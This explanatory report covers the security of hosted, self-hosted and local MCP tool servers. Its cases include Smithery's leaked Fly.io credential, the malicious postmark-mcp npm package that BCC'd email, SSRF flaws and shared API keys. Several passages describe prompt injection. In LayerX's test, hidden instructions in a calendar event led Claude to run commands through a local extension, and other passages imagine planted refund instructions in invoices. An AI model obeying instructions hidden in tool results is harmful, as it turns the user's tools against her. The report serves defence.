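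Smithery runs tool servers that other people write, which adds a fourth arrangement to the shared vendor server, the self-hosted server and the local server. For example, a developer writes a tool server for a web search service and submits the code to Smithery. Smithery runs the code, which makes it the server operator. In June 2025 it did this on machines of the cloud company Fly.io. The user signs up with the search company, gets a key and sends it to the hosted server with her requests. The search company may not know that the server exists.

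GitHub already stores the data its tool server handles, but Smithery has no prior relationship with the service a tool server connects to. A user who chooses a server hosted by Smithery therefore gives her key to a company that would otherwise never have seen it. She also has to trust the author of the server's code. In exchange, she has nothing to install, and no stranger's code runs on her laptop.

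On 10 June 2025, GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in how Smithery built servers from their authors' submissions. An author could make the build process include Smithery's own files, one of which held a credential for Smithery's Fly.io account. The credential gave its holder far more access than its task required, including the ability to run commands on 3,243 applications. Most of these were hosted tool servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own infrastructure.

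Smithery separated its customers by running each hosted server as its own application, but this didn't protect them in this case because one credential gave access to every application. Isolation between customers also has to cover the operator's administrative keys and build machines, which customers can't inspect.

An attacker with that credential could have read users' keys as they arrived. The researchers demonstrated this on one hosted server by recording incoming traffic and finding a key for Brave's search service in a request. An attacker could also have altered the tool results, for example by adding hidden instructions that might have led the model to misuse other tools the user had connected. GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have obtained keys belonging to thousands of customers, for hundreds of services.

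Most of the hosted servers used long-lived keys rather than OAuth to access the services behind them, and such keys often allow more than the tool needs. OAuth tokens would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. GitGuardian cites an attack earlier in 2025 on Salesloft, in which attackers used the company's stored OAuth secrets to access its customers' systems.

Smithery received the report on 13 June and acknowledged it the same day. It deployed a partial fix and replaced the exposed credential on 14 June, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its findings on 15 October. It reported no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, but didn't explain who had checked or how.

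No one outside Smithery was in a good position to stop an attack. Fly.io could have cancelled the credential, and the service vendors could have refused the users' keys, but only if they had known about the flaw. The developers who wrote the hosted servers could have done nothing.

### How concentrated remote tool servers are

Smithery's 3,000 servers raise the question of how many tool servers would fail together if one large company had a problem. Sohail (2026) tried to measure this in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, a paper for an October 2026 workshop on network infrastructure for AI agents. He took server addresses from two public directories, using all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery's registry. The 150 were the 50 most used, the 50 ranked 201 to 250 and the 50 ranked 1,001 to 1,050.

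Only 76 of these 179 addresses accepted a connection within five seconds, 20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery's. Many of the others were probably abandoned. Sohail looked up which company's network each working address belonged to. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had 65 of the 76, or 85.5 per cent. Google, Amazon and one smaller network had three each, and two more networks had one each.

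To express this as one number, Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each company's share. If one company has everything the index is 1, and if ten companies have equal shares it is 0.1. For the 76 servers it comes to:

```
(65² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 76²  =  4254 / 5776  ≈  0.736
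```

Sohail counts an index above 0.25 as highly concentrated, but most of the result comes from the choice of sample. All 56 working addresses from Smithery's registry belong to one web domain that Smithery controls, and Sohail tried five times as many addresses from Smithery as from the official registry. Sohail acknowledges this imbalance when discussing Smithery's share, but still calculates the index from the combined sample.

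If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, as their shared domain suggests, only nine of the 20 servers from the official registry are on it. The index for those 20 is (9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 20², or 0.275. That is just above the threshold, but the sample is so small that moving two servers from Cloudflare to other networks would bring the index below it. The study is much stronger evidence that Smithery's servers depend on one network than that remote tool servers in general do.

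The measurement also shows which network answers requests, which may not be where the server runs. GitGuardian found Smithery's hosted servers on Fly.io's machines in June 2025, while Sohail places Smithery's addresses with Cloudflare. Smithery may have moved them, but Cloudflare also receives traffic for customers and forwards it to machines elsewhere, so both findings could be true. Sohail also dates his measurements to June 2025, which is puzzling because the official registry did not open until that September. He counts each address once, regardless of how many users it has, and his data doesn't include private company servers.

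Dependence on one network can cause outages. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disabled a storage service that Asana's tool server relied on. Asana (2025) reported that about 100 users got errors or could not reach the server over three hours, and that it lost no data. Asana ran the server under its own name, and few of its customers can have known that it depended on Cloudflare. The harm was small and very different from that of a stolen credential, because a network failure interrupts many servers but doesn't by itself give anyone access to them.

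Sohail's findings on sign-in are more favourable to large hosts. Of the 56 Smithery-hosted servers, 53 required a login before listing their tools, and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers from the official registry, ten required a login and seven listed their tools to anyone. Smithery requires the login at its own gateway, so a server's author doesn't have to remember to add it. But careful authors may also prefer such a platform, so Sohail rightly doesn't treat the difference as proof that hosting causes it.

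The login requirement prevents outsiders from checking a server's tool definitions for hidden instructions. Sohail ran an automated scanner on the seven open servers and it found nothing harmful, but it could not examine the 63 that required a login. A company needs credentials to inspect one of those servers.

### One fix for every customer

The main argument for shared servers is that when the operator fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix at once. When Asana corrected its code, about 1,000 customers had nothing to install. Smithery finished its fix two days after learning of the problem, and the developers of some 3,000 servers did not have to do anything.

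Organisations that run their own servers must each fix flaws themselves. For three of the five October 2026 flaws in the TypeScript library, operators had to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. Cornelißen advised anyone running such a server to set aside an hour that week. The operator of a shared server could do that hour's work once for all its customers. A thousand organisations running their own servers would need a thousand hours, and some would never hear of the flaw. GitHub's lockdown-mode bug put organisations with their own copies in the same position.

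This argument applies only after someone has found a flaw. Asana's bug was live for about five weeks before Asana noticed it, and Mittwald's attacker had eight days. Customers could not have shortened their exposure in either case except by not using the server. Fixing the flaw also doesn't recover data that has already leaked. Mittwald could revoke every token centrally, but its customers still had to search their own projects for SSH users that the attacker might have added.

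A self-hosted server has a further protection against mix-ups like Asana's. If it holds only one organisation's credentials and gets its data through the service's ordinary API, even a badly written server can't fetch another organisation's data, because the service would refuse the request. Colleagues might still see each other's files. A shared vendor server can have the same protection if it passes each user's own credential to the API, which then checks access as well. But the server then handles a large number of working credentials, like those Mittwald's attacker stole.

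For a small business with nobody to read security notices, the service vendor's shared server is usually the better choice, as long as the business gives it narrow permissions. If the business ran its own copy, a flaw would probably go unpatched for much longer than five weeks. The case for a third-party host is weaker, because it adds another company that holds the user's keys, and the service vendor may offer its own server. An organisation with competent administrators and sensitive data has better reason to run its own copy, where strangers can't open an account.

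Local servers get fixes only when the user or an automatic update installs a new version. Automatic updates narrow the delay compared with a shared server, but they install whatever the package's publisher releases, which in the case of postmark-mcp was malicious code.

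## A malicious update to a local server: the postmark-mcp package

npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download other people's code. In September 2025 it carried a package called postmark-mcp, which appeared to be a tool server for Postmark, a company that delivers email for businesses. With it, a model could send invoices, password resets or newsletters from the user's Postmark account. After a run of harmless versions, an update began sending a copy of every message to a stranger. Koi Security, the company that discovered this, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

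### Ten days on npm

Postmark kept the code for its genuine tool server on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the server offered four tools, which sent an email, sent an email from a template, listed the templates and read delivery statistics. Somebody else copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. The name was free because Postmark, as it later confirmed, had never published its server there. npm gives a plain name like `postmark-mcp` to the first account that claims it, and reserves only names with a prefix, such as `@postman/`, for the prefix's owner.

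The Hacker News (2025) reports that the account "phanpak", which maintained 31 other packages, uploaded the package on 15 September. Koi traced the account to a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of genuine projects. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the BCC field of each outgoing message, so the address received a copy without being visible to the other recipients.

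The package was harmless for two days, according to the dates in The Hacker News. Koi warned more generally that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and Postmark described a publisher who built trust over 15 versions. Koi also speculated about what might lead an honest developer to betray his users, while Postmark called the package a fake from the start. The short interval fits Postmark's claim better, but the developer never explained himself.

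Koi, which sells software that screens packages, says its software caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 appeared. It published its report on 25 September, eight days after the release. The developer did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws and malware in open-source packages, followed on 26 September and marks the package as malicious from 1.0.16 onwards. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists 1.0.18 as malware, so there was at least one later version.

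### Why neither the user nor the model noticed

Suppose the small-business owner asks her AI product to email a customer about an overdue invoice. The model produces a tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The host application can show her all of this. After she approves it, the tool server on her laptop adds the extra recipient, sends the message and returns an ordinary success result. The tool definitions could stay the same, so a host application that checked them for changes would find none.

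The server also sent the stolen copy through Postmark's ordinary API, by adding one more recipient to the message. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would therefore not have prevented the theft. The extra recipient appeared in the sender's email logs, and Koi advised users to search those logs for giftshop.club.

Moving the process off the laptop wouldn't have helped either. If a company had run postmark-mcp on its own infrastructure for all its staff, the same line of code would have copied everyone's mail. The attacker needed control of the code and a server with a working Postmark key, regardless of who owned the machine.

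### Downloads and victims

The Hacker News reports a total of 1,643 downloads, and Koi reports 1,500 "every single week". The package was on npm for only about ten days, so the two figures must largely count the same downloads, although Koi's wording suggests a steady stream over a long period.

Neither figure measures the number of users. npm counts every download, including those by automated programs that copy or scan new packages, and someone who downloaded three versions is counted three times. Some downloads also took place before 17 September and delivered harmless code.

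Koi estimated the damage as follows:

```
1,500 downloads × 20% in active use        =  300 organisations
300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day  =  3,000 to 15,000 emails a day
```

Only the figure of 1,500 downloads was measured. Koi presents the rest as a guess and gives no data for the share in active use or the number of emails. The calculation also treats every active download as a separate organisation. The true number of victims could therefore be far below 300. Postmark could probably have counted the messages its systems delivered to giftshop.club, but it gave no figure in its statement.

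### The launch command and the publisher's power

Host applications start many local servers with npx, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it. The user's settings contain the command, and a few characters at the end of it determine who chooses the version:

```
npx -y postmark-mcp@latest    checks for the newest version at each start
npx -y postmark-mcp@1.0.15    runs version 1.0.15 only
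```

The `-y` answers "yes" in advance when npx asks whether to install the package.

With the first command, any new version the publisher releases will run on the user's laptop the next time her editor starts the server, without her approving or installing anything. Whoever controls the npm account, including anyone who steals its password, can change what runs on her machine for as long as the command stays in her settings. Such commands are common. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* uses `@playwright/mcp@latest`, a server for controlling a web browser, as its example of a local server. If the command gives no version, npx generally reuses a copy it has already downloaded, so updates arrive less predictably. Koi did not report which kind of command the users of postmark-mcp had.

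The second command pins the version. npm does not let a publisher replace the contents of a version after release, so a user who had pinned 1.0.15 would never have received the malicious line. But the pin covers only the package itself. Most packages depend on others, and npx may choose newer versions of those when it installs the server on another machine.

Pinning also preserves whatever version the user started with, so somebody who installed postmark-mcp on 18 September and pinned the current version would have pinned malware. A pin is most useful to people who examine a version first, or at least wait for others to do so. A company that waited two weeks before installing new releases would have avoided this attack, because Koi's report came out after eight days. The same delay would hold back security fixes, so the company would need a way to let urgent ones through.

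A bundled installer solves the problem of the other packages a server relies on. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 as "desktop extensions" for Claude Desktop, and it became part of the MCP project that November. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a bundle as a ZIP archive that contains the server, the packages it relies on and a file describing its settings. The user double-clicks the bundle to install it and gets exactly the files the author packed.

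How long she keeps those files depends on where the bundle came from. According to Anthropic's support documentation, extensions from its official directory update automatically by default, while users must install new versions of privately shared bundles by hand. A private bundle therefore works much like a pinned version. The publisher of a directory extension can still send new code to the laptop, but Anthropic reviews submissions for quality and security, whereas postmark-mcp reached npm without such a review. The value of the review depends on whether it also covers updates, because a reviewer who had looked only at version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp would have passed it.

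Semgrep notes that anyone who had used Postmark's own code from GitHub would have been safe. Using the publisher's own code protects against impostors, but genuine publishers can lose control of their packages. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one developer's packages to another's, reached the official tool server of Postman, an unrelated company that makes software for testing APIs. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 as malicious. Users whose command ended in `@latest` could have received the malware even though they had chosen the right publisher. Pinning an earlier version would have protected them.

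### Installed copies after the deletion

When the developer deleted postmark-mcp, npm stopped offering it for download, but the copies users had already downloaded stayed on their machines. npm has no connection to installed programs and cannot stop them, so a copy of version 1.0.16 would still start as usual and keep copying mail.

The deletion probably broke the email tool for users of `@latest`, because npx has to check the registry for the newest version and normally reports an error if the package no longer exists. Some of those users would have looked for the reason. A user with a permanently installed copy would have had no such warning. Koi wrote that every one of the 1,500 weekly downloads was "still compromised" after the deletion. This overstates the problem, since some of those copies were harmless versions and others had probably never run.

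Postmark and Koi told users to remove the package, check their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email while it was active. It would be sensible to replace the Postmark key as well. The line of code Koi found did not copy the key, but the server needed it to send mail, so the publisher's code could have read it.

Users had to do this work themselves, after hearing about the problem from the news or a security scanner. Nobody had a list of the people who had installed postmark-mcp, whereas Asana could write to every customer who had used its server, and Mittwald could revoke every session token.

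### What a local server can reach

The malicious version used only the access that an email server needs. It could have taken much more, because an unconfined local server has the same privileges as the host application. Such a server can usually read the user's documents, SSH keys for other computers, and settings files that may contain keys for other tool servers. It can also start other programs and send out what it finds. On an office laptop, it may be able to contact machines on the company's internal network.

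Some packages run code when they are installed, before the model has seen any of their tools. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* describes the npm package mcp-server-postgres, which imitated the MCP project's tool server for the Postgres database. As soon as npm installed it, the package sent the computer's name, the current folder and details of the system to an outside address. The address contained the words "canary-log", so this may have been a researcher's experiment. A thief could use the same method, and a prompt asking the user to approve each tool call would appear too late to stop it.

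A local server can be dangerous even without malicious code if nothing limits what it can do. In February 2026 the security company LayerX described such a case in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Its researchers put instructions into a calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event through a calendar tool, then carried out the instructions with a local extension that could run commands. LayerX found that the extensions ran with full system privileges and no sandbox to limit the files and network addresses they could use.

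According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". The attack works only if the user has installed an extension that can run commands. But the user's calendar accepts invitations from strangers, and the user may not realise that connecting it gives those strangers a way to reach that extension. A sandbox would have limited what the commands could do, but it would not have stopped Claude from following the instructions.

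### What one-click installation requires

In July 2025, two months before the postmark-mcp attack, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed rules for host applications that let users add a local server with one click. The MCP project adopted the rules. Before running anything, the application must show the user the exact command with all its arguments, warn that running it may be dangerous, get explicit approval, and allow the user to cancel.

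The Model Context Protocol security guidance repeats these requirements. It also recommends that the application highlight suspicious commands, such as one that deletes files, and run the server in a sandbox with minimal access, letting the user grant more when the server needs it. An application can therefore meet the requirements without providing a sandbox.

For postmark-mcp, a dialog that met every requirement would have shown `npx -y postmark-mcp@latest`. The command looks harmless, and so was the code it ran until 17 September. The command did not change when version 1.0.16 arrived, so nothing would have prompted the application to request approval again. The rules give better protection against links that contain a harmful command, if the user reads the command. Delimarsky acknowledges that some people will approve such commands despite the warning.

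The host application has to check commands because MCP's development kits do not. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the official kits pass commands to the operating system unchecked, and that Anthropic declined to change this and called it "expected". A stdio connection is meant to start a program, so a kit cannot easily tell a legitimate command from a malicious one. Some makers of host applications may assume that the kit protects their users.

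### What host applications do now

According to Delimarsky, the code editors VS Code and Cursor already asked for consent in July 2025. VS Code asks the user to confirm that she trusts a server when it starts for the first time. The MCP rules call for the dialog to show the command, but VS Code's dialog only links to the server's configuration, which contains the command. VS Code skips the question if she starts the server directly from the configuration file.

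A project's own files can also define tool servers. According to VS Code's security guidance, these servers can start without a separate prompt once the user has marked the project as trusted. Programmers often download a stranger's project and trust it so they can work on it, and few are likely to read its server settings first.

VS Code goes beyond the required minimum with a sandbox for local servers, but the user has to switch it on for each server, and it works only on macOS and Linux. According to VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*, it is also unavailable to servers set up in the portable format that GitHub's Copilot also reads. When the sandbox is on, VS Code stops asking for approval before each of the server's tool calls, on the assumption that the environment is controlled. This is a poor trade-off for an email server, because the sandbox protects the laptop but doesn't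 stop the model from sending a message by mistake, and the user no longer sees the message before it goes out.

In Claude Desktop, the installation screen for an extension shows a description, the permissions and settings it needs, and an "Install" button. The edition for organisations that run Claude on another company's infrastructure is stricter in some respects. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* explains that this edition turns desktop extensions off by default. It also warns users who install a plugin from outside the organisation that the plugin may run code on their device, but it does not repeat the warning when the plugin updates. Extensions do not need a digital signature by default, though administrators can require one. A signature shows who packaged the files, so it would not have exposed a publisher who signed his own malware.

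These applications therefore obtain most of the required consent, but they usually do not require new consent when a server is updated, and sandboxing is optional or absent. A sandbox for the AI agent may not cover its tool servers. Docker offers a sandbox that confines the agent, but a local server started by a command runs outside it, directly on the user's machine.

### An operator who has not read the code

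Everyone who installed postmark-mcp became a server operator, but probably few of them read the code, and a user who tried might have read the wrong copy. npm does not require a package to match any public code, and a user who searched GitHub for the name would have found Postmark's genuine repository, which did not contain the added line. Even a user who read the right file on the first day would have had to read it again two days and some fifteen versions later to find that line.

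A developer who runs GitHub's server on her laptop relies on a publisher that already stores her code. The users of postmark-mcp were instead relying on a stranger, though they thought the publisher was Postmark, which already handled their email.

Employers may not know that their staff are running tool servers. Koi says that local servers seldom appear in a company's software inventory and bypass its checks on new suppliers. Koi sells a product that addresses this problem, but the claim is plausible, since a one-line command in a settings file is enough to install a server. Some host applications let administrators block such commands centrally.

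### A local server with no outside service

For some tasks, running a tool server locally does reduce the number of parties a user has to trust. Suppose the business owner keeps her invoices as files on her laptop and wants a model to search them and draft reminders. The server needs no account with another company and no access token. She, or someone who helps her, downloads one version of it together with the packages it relies on, checks the code and starts it from the disk. In VS Code the settings could look like this, with an invented server:

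```json
{
  "servers": {
    "invoiceFiles": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/home/owner/invoice-files-2.3.1/index.js"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["${workspaceFolder}/drafts"],
          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The command runs files that are already on the laptop, so a new release on npm doesn't affect it. The server may write only to the drafts folder. The settings list no network domains, so the sandbox should block any attempt to send data out. Reading is less restricted. VS Code has a rule to deny access to particular files, but no rule to limit the server's reading to one folder, so the owner must list each sensitive location, as the example does for her SSH keys.

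If the publisher later turned malicious, his new code would not reach her. There would be no server operator who could mix up her invoices with another customer's, as might have happened at Asana, and no hosting company holding her keys, as Smithery held its users' keys. She would have to install fixes herself, but an unpatched flaw can do much less harm in a server with no credentials and no network access.

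She still has to trust the AI vendor, whose model receives whatever the server reads from her files. If she also connects an email server, instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice could lead the model to email her files to someone, much as LayerX's calendar event led Claude to a tool that could run commands. The sandbox confines one program and doesn't limit what the model does with that program's output.

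An email server cannot work this way because it needs a network connection and a key to send email. A user who wants to run one on her laptop can get the code from the email company itself, pin a version and occasionally check the sending log for recipients she does not recognise.

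## Servers run by an organisation: patching, shared credentials and private tunnels

A company whose employees all need the same tools can run one tool server for them instead of leaving each person to install a copy. Its administrators can then read the code, pin a version and check the logs for everyone. They also become responsible for a program that their colleagues depend on but can't repair themselves.

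### What the organisation controls

Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, builds an MCP server into the database. Customers can install the database on their own machines or rent it in Weaviate's cloud, and their control over the MCP server depends on which they choose. On a customer's own installation, the server is off until an administrator turns it on, and it offers only read tools until the administrator separately allows writing. In the cloud, the server can't be turned off, and it includes the write tool unless the customer selects a read-only setting.

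These defaults matter because a model can easily do damage with the write tool. According to Weaviate, an update replaces the whole stored record, so any field the model leaves out disappears. With the usual settings, a misspelt collection name creates a new collection instead of causing an error. Customers who run the database themselves can also rewrite the tool descriptions to warn about both problems.

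An organisation can also put its server on an internal network that outsiders can't reach, but many don't. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Some of those are meant to be public, but a public address makes any mistake much more serious. The security company Akamai found flaws in three published tool servers for databases, including missing authentication. One flaw, in the server for Apache Pinot, scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. On an internal network, only people and programs already inside could have exploited it directly.

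In return, the organisation has to keep the server running. If it crashes at night, nobody outside the company will restart it.

The organisation also has to keep its own users' work separate. The sales team, for example, shouldn't see a draft that the personnel department is working on. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, warns that since the July 2026 revision of MCP, anyone who reads a stored draft's identifier in a conversation can use that identifier as a credential. Servers that store each draft under its owner's verified identity don't have this problem, so the organisation has to find out which kind it has installed.

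### Keeping up with fixes

Installing a new version doesn't always fix a flaw. Cornelißen explains, for example, that operators also had to change their own code to stop the misdirected replies in MCP's TypeScript library.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a free tool server that connects models to databases, had a similar problem earlier. Version 0.25.0 added an option to restrict the host names clients may use to reach the server, to defend against hostile websites. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11624*, the option allows every host name by default so that existing set-ups keep working, and the server prints a warning when it starts. Installing the update therefore gave no added protection against this attack unless the administrator also restricted the host names.

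Administrators also have to learn that a flaw exists before they can patch it. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reported two flaws in packages for Laravel, a popular framework for building websites. One was in Laravel's MCP package. Neither flaw had a CVE number, the public identifier that many security scanners look for, so a company that relied on such a scanner might have missed both.

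Some customers learn of security flaws earlier than others. When Weaviate fixed two flaws in its database in late 2025, it patched its cloud customers' installations itself. It also gave customers with enterprise support contracts confidential notice before the announcement (Andreou, 2025, *Weaviate security release*). Organisations that ran the free version learned of the flaws at the same time as potential attackers. These organisations need an employee whose job includes reading such announcements and who can install an update the same day.

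### One shared key or a sign-in for each person

Suppose a company runs a tool server for its accounting service. Anna, a bookkeeper, may read invoices. Ben, the finance director, may also see salaries and issue refunds. To save time, an administrator creates one API key in Ben's account and stores it on the server.

Every call now reaches the accounting service with Ben's permissions and is recorded under his name. Anna's model can look up salaries and issue refunds, which the service wouldn't let Anna do if she logged in herself. If a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, the model has enough access to follow them.

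With per-user sign-in, Anna logs in to the accounting service through OAuth, and her calls carry a token with her own permissions. Those permissions don't cover the refund, so the service rejects it whatever request the model sends.

A third set-up looks like per-user sign-in but doesn't limit access in the same way. Anna signs in to the tool server with her company account, and the server then uses Ben's key to query the accounting service. The company can tell that Anna made the call, but the request reaches the accounting service under Ben's key, so only the tool server's own checks can stop her.

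| Set-up | What Anna's model can do | Name in the accounting service's records |
|---|---|---|
| One key from Ben's account | Read invoices, see salaries, issue refunds | Ben |
| Each person signs in to the accounting service | Read invoices | Anna |
| Each person signs in to the tool server, which uses Ben's key | Whatever the tool server's own checks allow | Ben |

The shared key can also be in the host application. On Claude's plans for organisations, an owner adds a connector (Anthropic's term for a connection to a tool server), and each member connects to it individually. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that members can normally reach only what their own accounts allow. The owner can instead enter an API key that Claude sends with every request, which gives everyone who uses the connector that key's access. Anthropic advises owners to choose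 a key limited to what all members should be able to reach.

Some services offer businesses only a credential for the whole organisation. Mastercard provides a tool server that merchants run in their own environment, using their own credentials for Mastercard's payment system. The server can create payment links, retrieve orders and issue refunds. The credentials identify the merchant rather than the employee, so the merchant presumably has to build its own rules about which employees may issue refunds.

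Each Weaviate key has a role, so a company can give one AI agent a key with the read-only "viewer" role and another a key that can write. The server shows every tool to both agents and refuses a forbidden call only when the model makes it. These keys control access less precisely than a sign-in for each person, but they limit the damage a single agent can do.

A shared key is reasonable for material that every employee may read, such as a staff handbook. It is quick to set up and keeps working when the person who created it is on holiday. Per-user sign-in is worth the extra work for accounts, personnel files and anything else that only some employees may see. It also makes a leak easier to deal with, because the company can cancel one person's token without cutting off everybody else.

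### Request forgery in five organisations' servers

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that five organisations fixed the same type of flaw in their tool servers. They were Google, Weaviate, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported the flaw to all five.

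Many tools fetch something from an address, such as a page of documentation, and the model supplies all or part of that address as an argument. If the server fetches any address it receives, anyone who can influence the model can choose where the server sends its requests, an attack known as server-side request forgery. Instructions hidden in a document may be enough to influence the model in this way.

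The attacker benefits from the server's position on the network. He can't open a company's internal staff directory from outside, but a tool server on the same network may be able to, and it returns what it finds as a tool result. A careful server therefore makes several checks before it fetches anything:

```
address requested     https://docs.example.com/refunds
1. host name          is docs.example.com on the list of allowed hosts?
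2. network address    does the name lead to a public machine, not an internal one?
3. redirects          if the reply points to another address, repeat 1 and 2 for it
```

Google's Toolbox lacked the second and third checks. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that the Toolbox cleaned up users' text but followed redirects without restriction and never checked the destination's network address. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched pages. According to Mohiuddin, one checked the host name against a list and the other fetched any address it received.

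Where the server is hosted determines which network is at risk. On a shared vendor server, the flaw could expose the vendor's internal systems. On a self-hosted server, it could expose the organisation's own systems, and on a laptop, it could expose whatever the laptop can reach, which may be a lot in an office. If a server has this flaw, a company that moves it in-house to protect its data also brings the flaw closer to that data.

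Hosting also determines who has to install the fix. Google publishes Toolbox, and other organisations run it. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* identifies the fix as a change to the public code. Google could release that change but couldn't install it on those organisations' machines. The new version also includes lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, which an operator may need to adapt to their network.

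JPMorgan's server is published code too. J.P. Morgan's *Model Context Protocol* describes what appears to be the same program, a server that searches the bank's payment product documentation. Developers download it from GitHub and run it themselves. Mohiuddin wrote that the bank had "deployed" a fix, but other people are protected only once they download the new version. The bank had adapted the program from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank seems to have added the flaw itself.

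Weaviate runs its software in its own cloud, and customers also run it on their own machines. The fix allows a module that connects the database to Google's services to contact only Google's own hosts. If Weaviate followed its practice from 2025, it patched the cloud itself and left other customers to update their own copies.

DINUM's server gives models read-only access to France's public data platform. data.gouv.fr's *INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE* invites users to connect their chatbots to it, so it is a running service. People can also host the code themselves, according to a copy of the project's description at Glama, a directory of tool servers. DINUM could fix its own service for everyone connected to it, but anyone running a private copy had to update it themselves. Because the data is public, the main risk was to the networks where the copies ran.

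Tangerang's city government fixed its own server. It is unclear whether anybody else runs the code.

| Tool server | Running service or published code | Who had to apply the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Published code | Every organisation that runs it |
| JPMorgan's documentation server | Published code | Every developer who had downloaded it |
| Weaviate | Both | Weaviate for its cloud; other customers for their own installations |
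| DINUM's data.gouv.fr server | Both | DINUM for its service; anyone who runs a copy |
| Tangerang | Unclear | The city, and anyone else who runs the code |

In at least four of the five cases, other people still had work to do after the headline that an organisation had "fixed" its server. An administrator who read the headline and assumed Google had dealt with the problem could still be running version 1.4.0.

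Mohiuddin had argued in May that the flaw was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The five cases fit his prediction, but without a count of the servers he examined and found free of it, we can't tell how common the flaw is. He is also the only source for some of the details, though Google's advisory credits him. He says that five US federal tool servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

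One of the Laravel flaws from September was of the same type. Laravel's AI package fetched files from client-supplied addresses without checking the addresses. That package isn't a tool server, which suggests that the cause is broader than MCP. Web developers have long made this mistake when outsiders could choose an address for the server to fetch. With a tool server, a model can choose the address, often after reading text from an untrusted source.

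Mohiuddin, using the surname Syed, has also submitted a proposal to the internet's main standards body, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026). The MCP specification has binding rules about tokens, so the proposal goes too far when it states that the specification sets no binding security requirements. But an operator still can't assume that a server that follows the protocol checks the addresses it fetches.

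An organisation that runs its own server can use a firewall to limit what the server can reach, even if the server's own checks fail. For example, a rule that lets a documentation server contact only the documentation website stops it from reaching the staff directory. Customers of a shared vendor server have to trust the vendor to do this.

### Why a private server needs a tunnel

A host application that runs in an AI vendor's cloud can't directly reach a server on an organisation's internal network. Claude, for example, contacts remote tool servers from Anthropic's machines even when an employee is using the desktop application, so it can't reach an internal server even if the employee's laptop can. Local servers set up in the desktop application's configuration file are an exception, because they use the laptop's own connection.

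The company could give the server a public address or open its firewall to Anthropic's published network addresses, but some security policies forbid both. With a tunnel, a program inside the network instead opens an outbound connection, as a web browser does, and the AI vendor's requests come back over it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tunnels, but they route the traffic differently.

### Anthropic's tunnel

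The customer runs two programs inside its network, a connector from the network company Cloudflare and a proxy from Anthropic. An employee might ask Claude a question that requires the customer's internal documentation server.

1. Before she asks, the connector has already opened an outgoing connection to Cloudflare's network, and it keeps that connection open.
2. Claude produces a tool call. Anthropic's cloud encrypts it and sends it to an address that belongs to the customer's tunnel, such as `docs.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`.
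3. Cloudflare carries the encrypted call over the open connection to the connector, which hands it to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the call, looks up which internal server "docs" refers to, checks that this server's address is in an allowed private range, and forwards the call.
5. The tool result goes back to Anthropic along the same path.

The encryption in the second step is separate from the tunnel's own encryption. During set-up, the customer's software generates the keys and registers a certificate with Anthropic, which won't connect without one. The private keys stay with the customer, so Cloudflare can't read the calls or the results. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare does receive other information, including the network address and a fingerprint of the customer's machine, the timing and volume of the traffic, and the name of the tunnel. Someone with that information could tell,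 for example, that a company's staff use Claude heavily on Monday mornings.

Anthropic and the customer can both read everything that passes through the tunnel. A thief who obtained both the tunnel's token and one of the private keys could read it too by posing as the customer's proxy, and the calls they received could include employees' OAuth tokens. Anthropic tells customers to replace both secrets on a schedule and after any suspected leak.

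If the customer stops the connector or the proxy, Claude can no longer reach the servers behind them. Employees whose software connects to those servers over the internal network can still use them.

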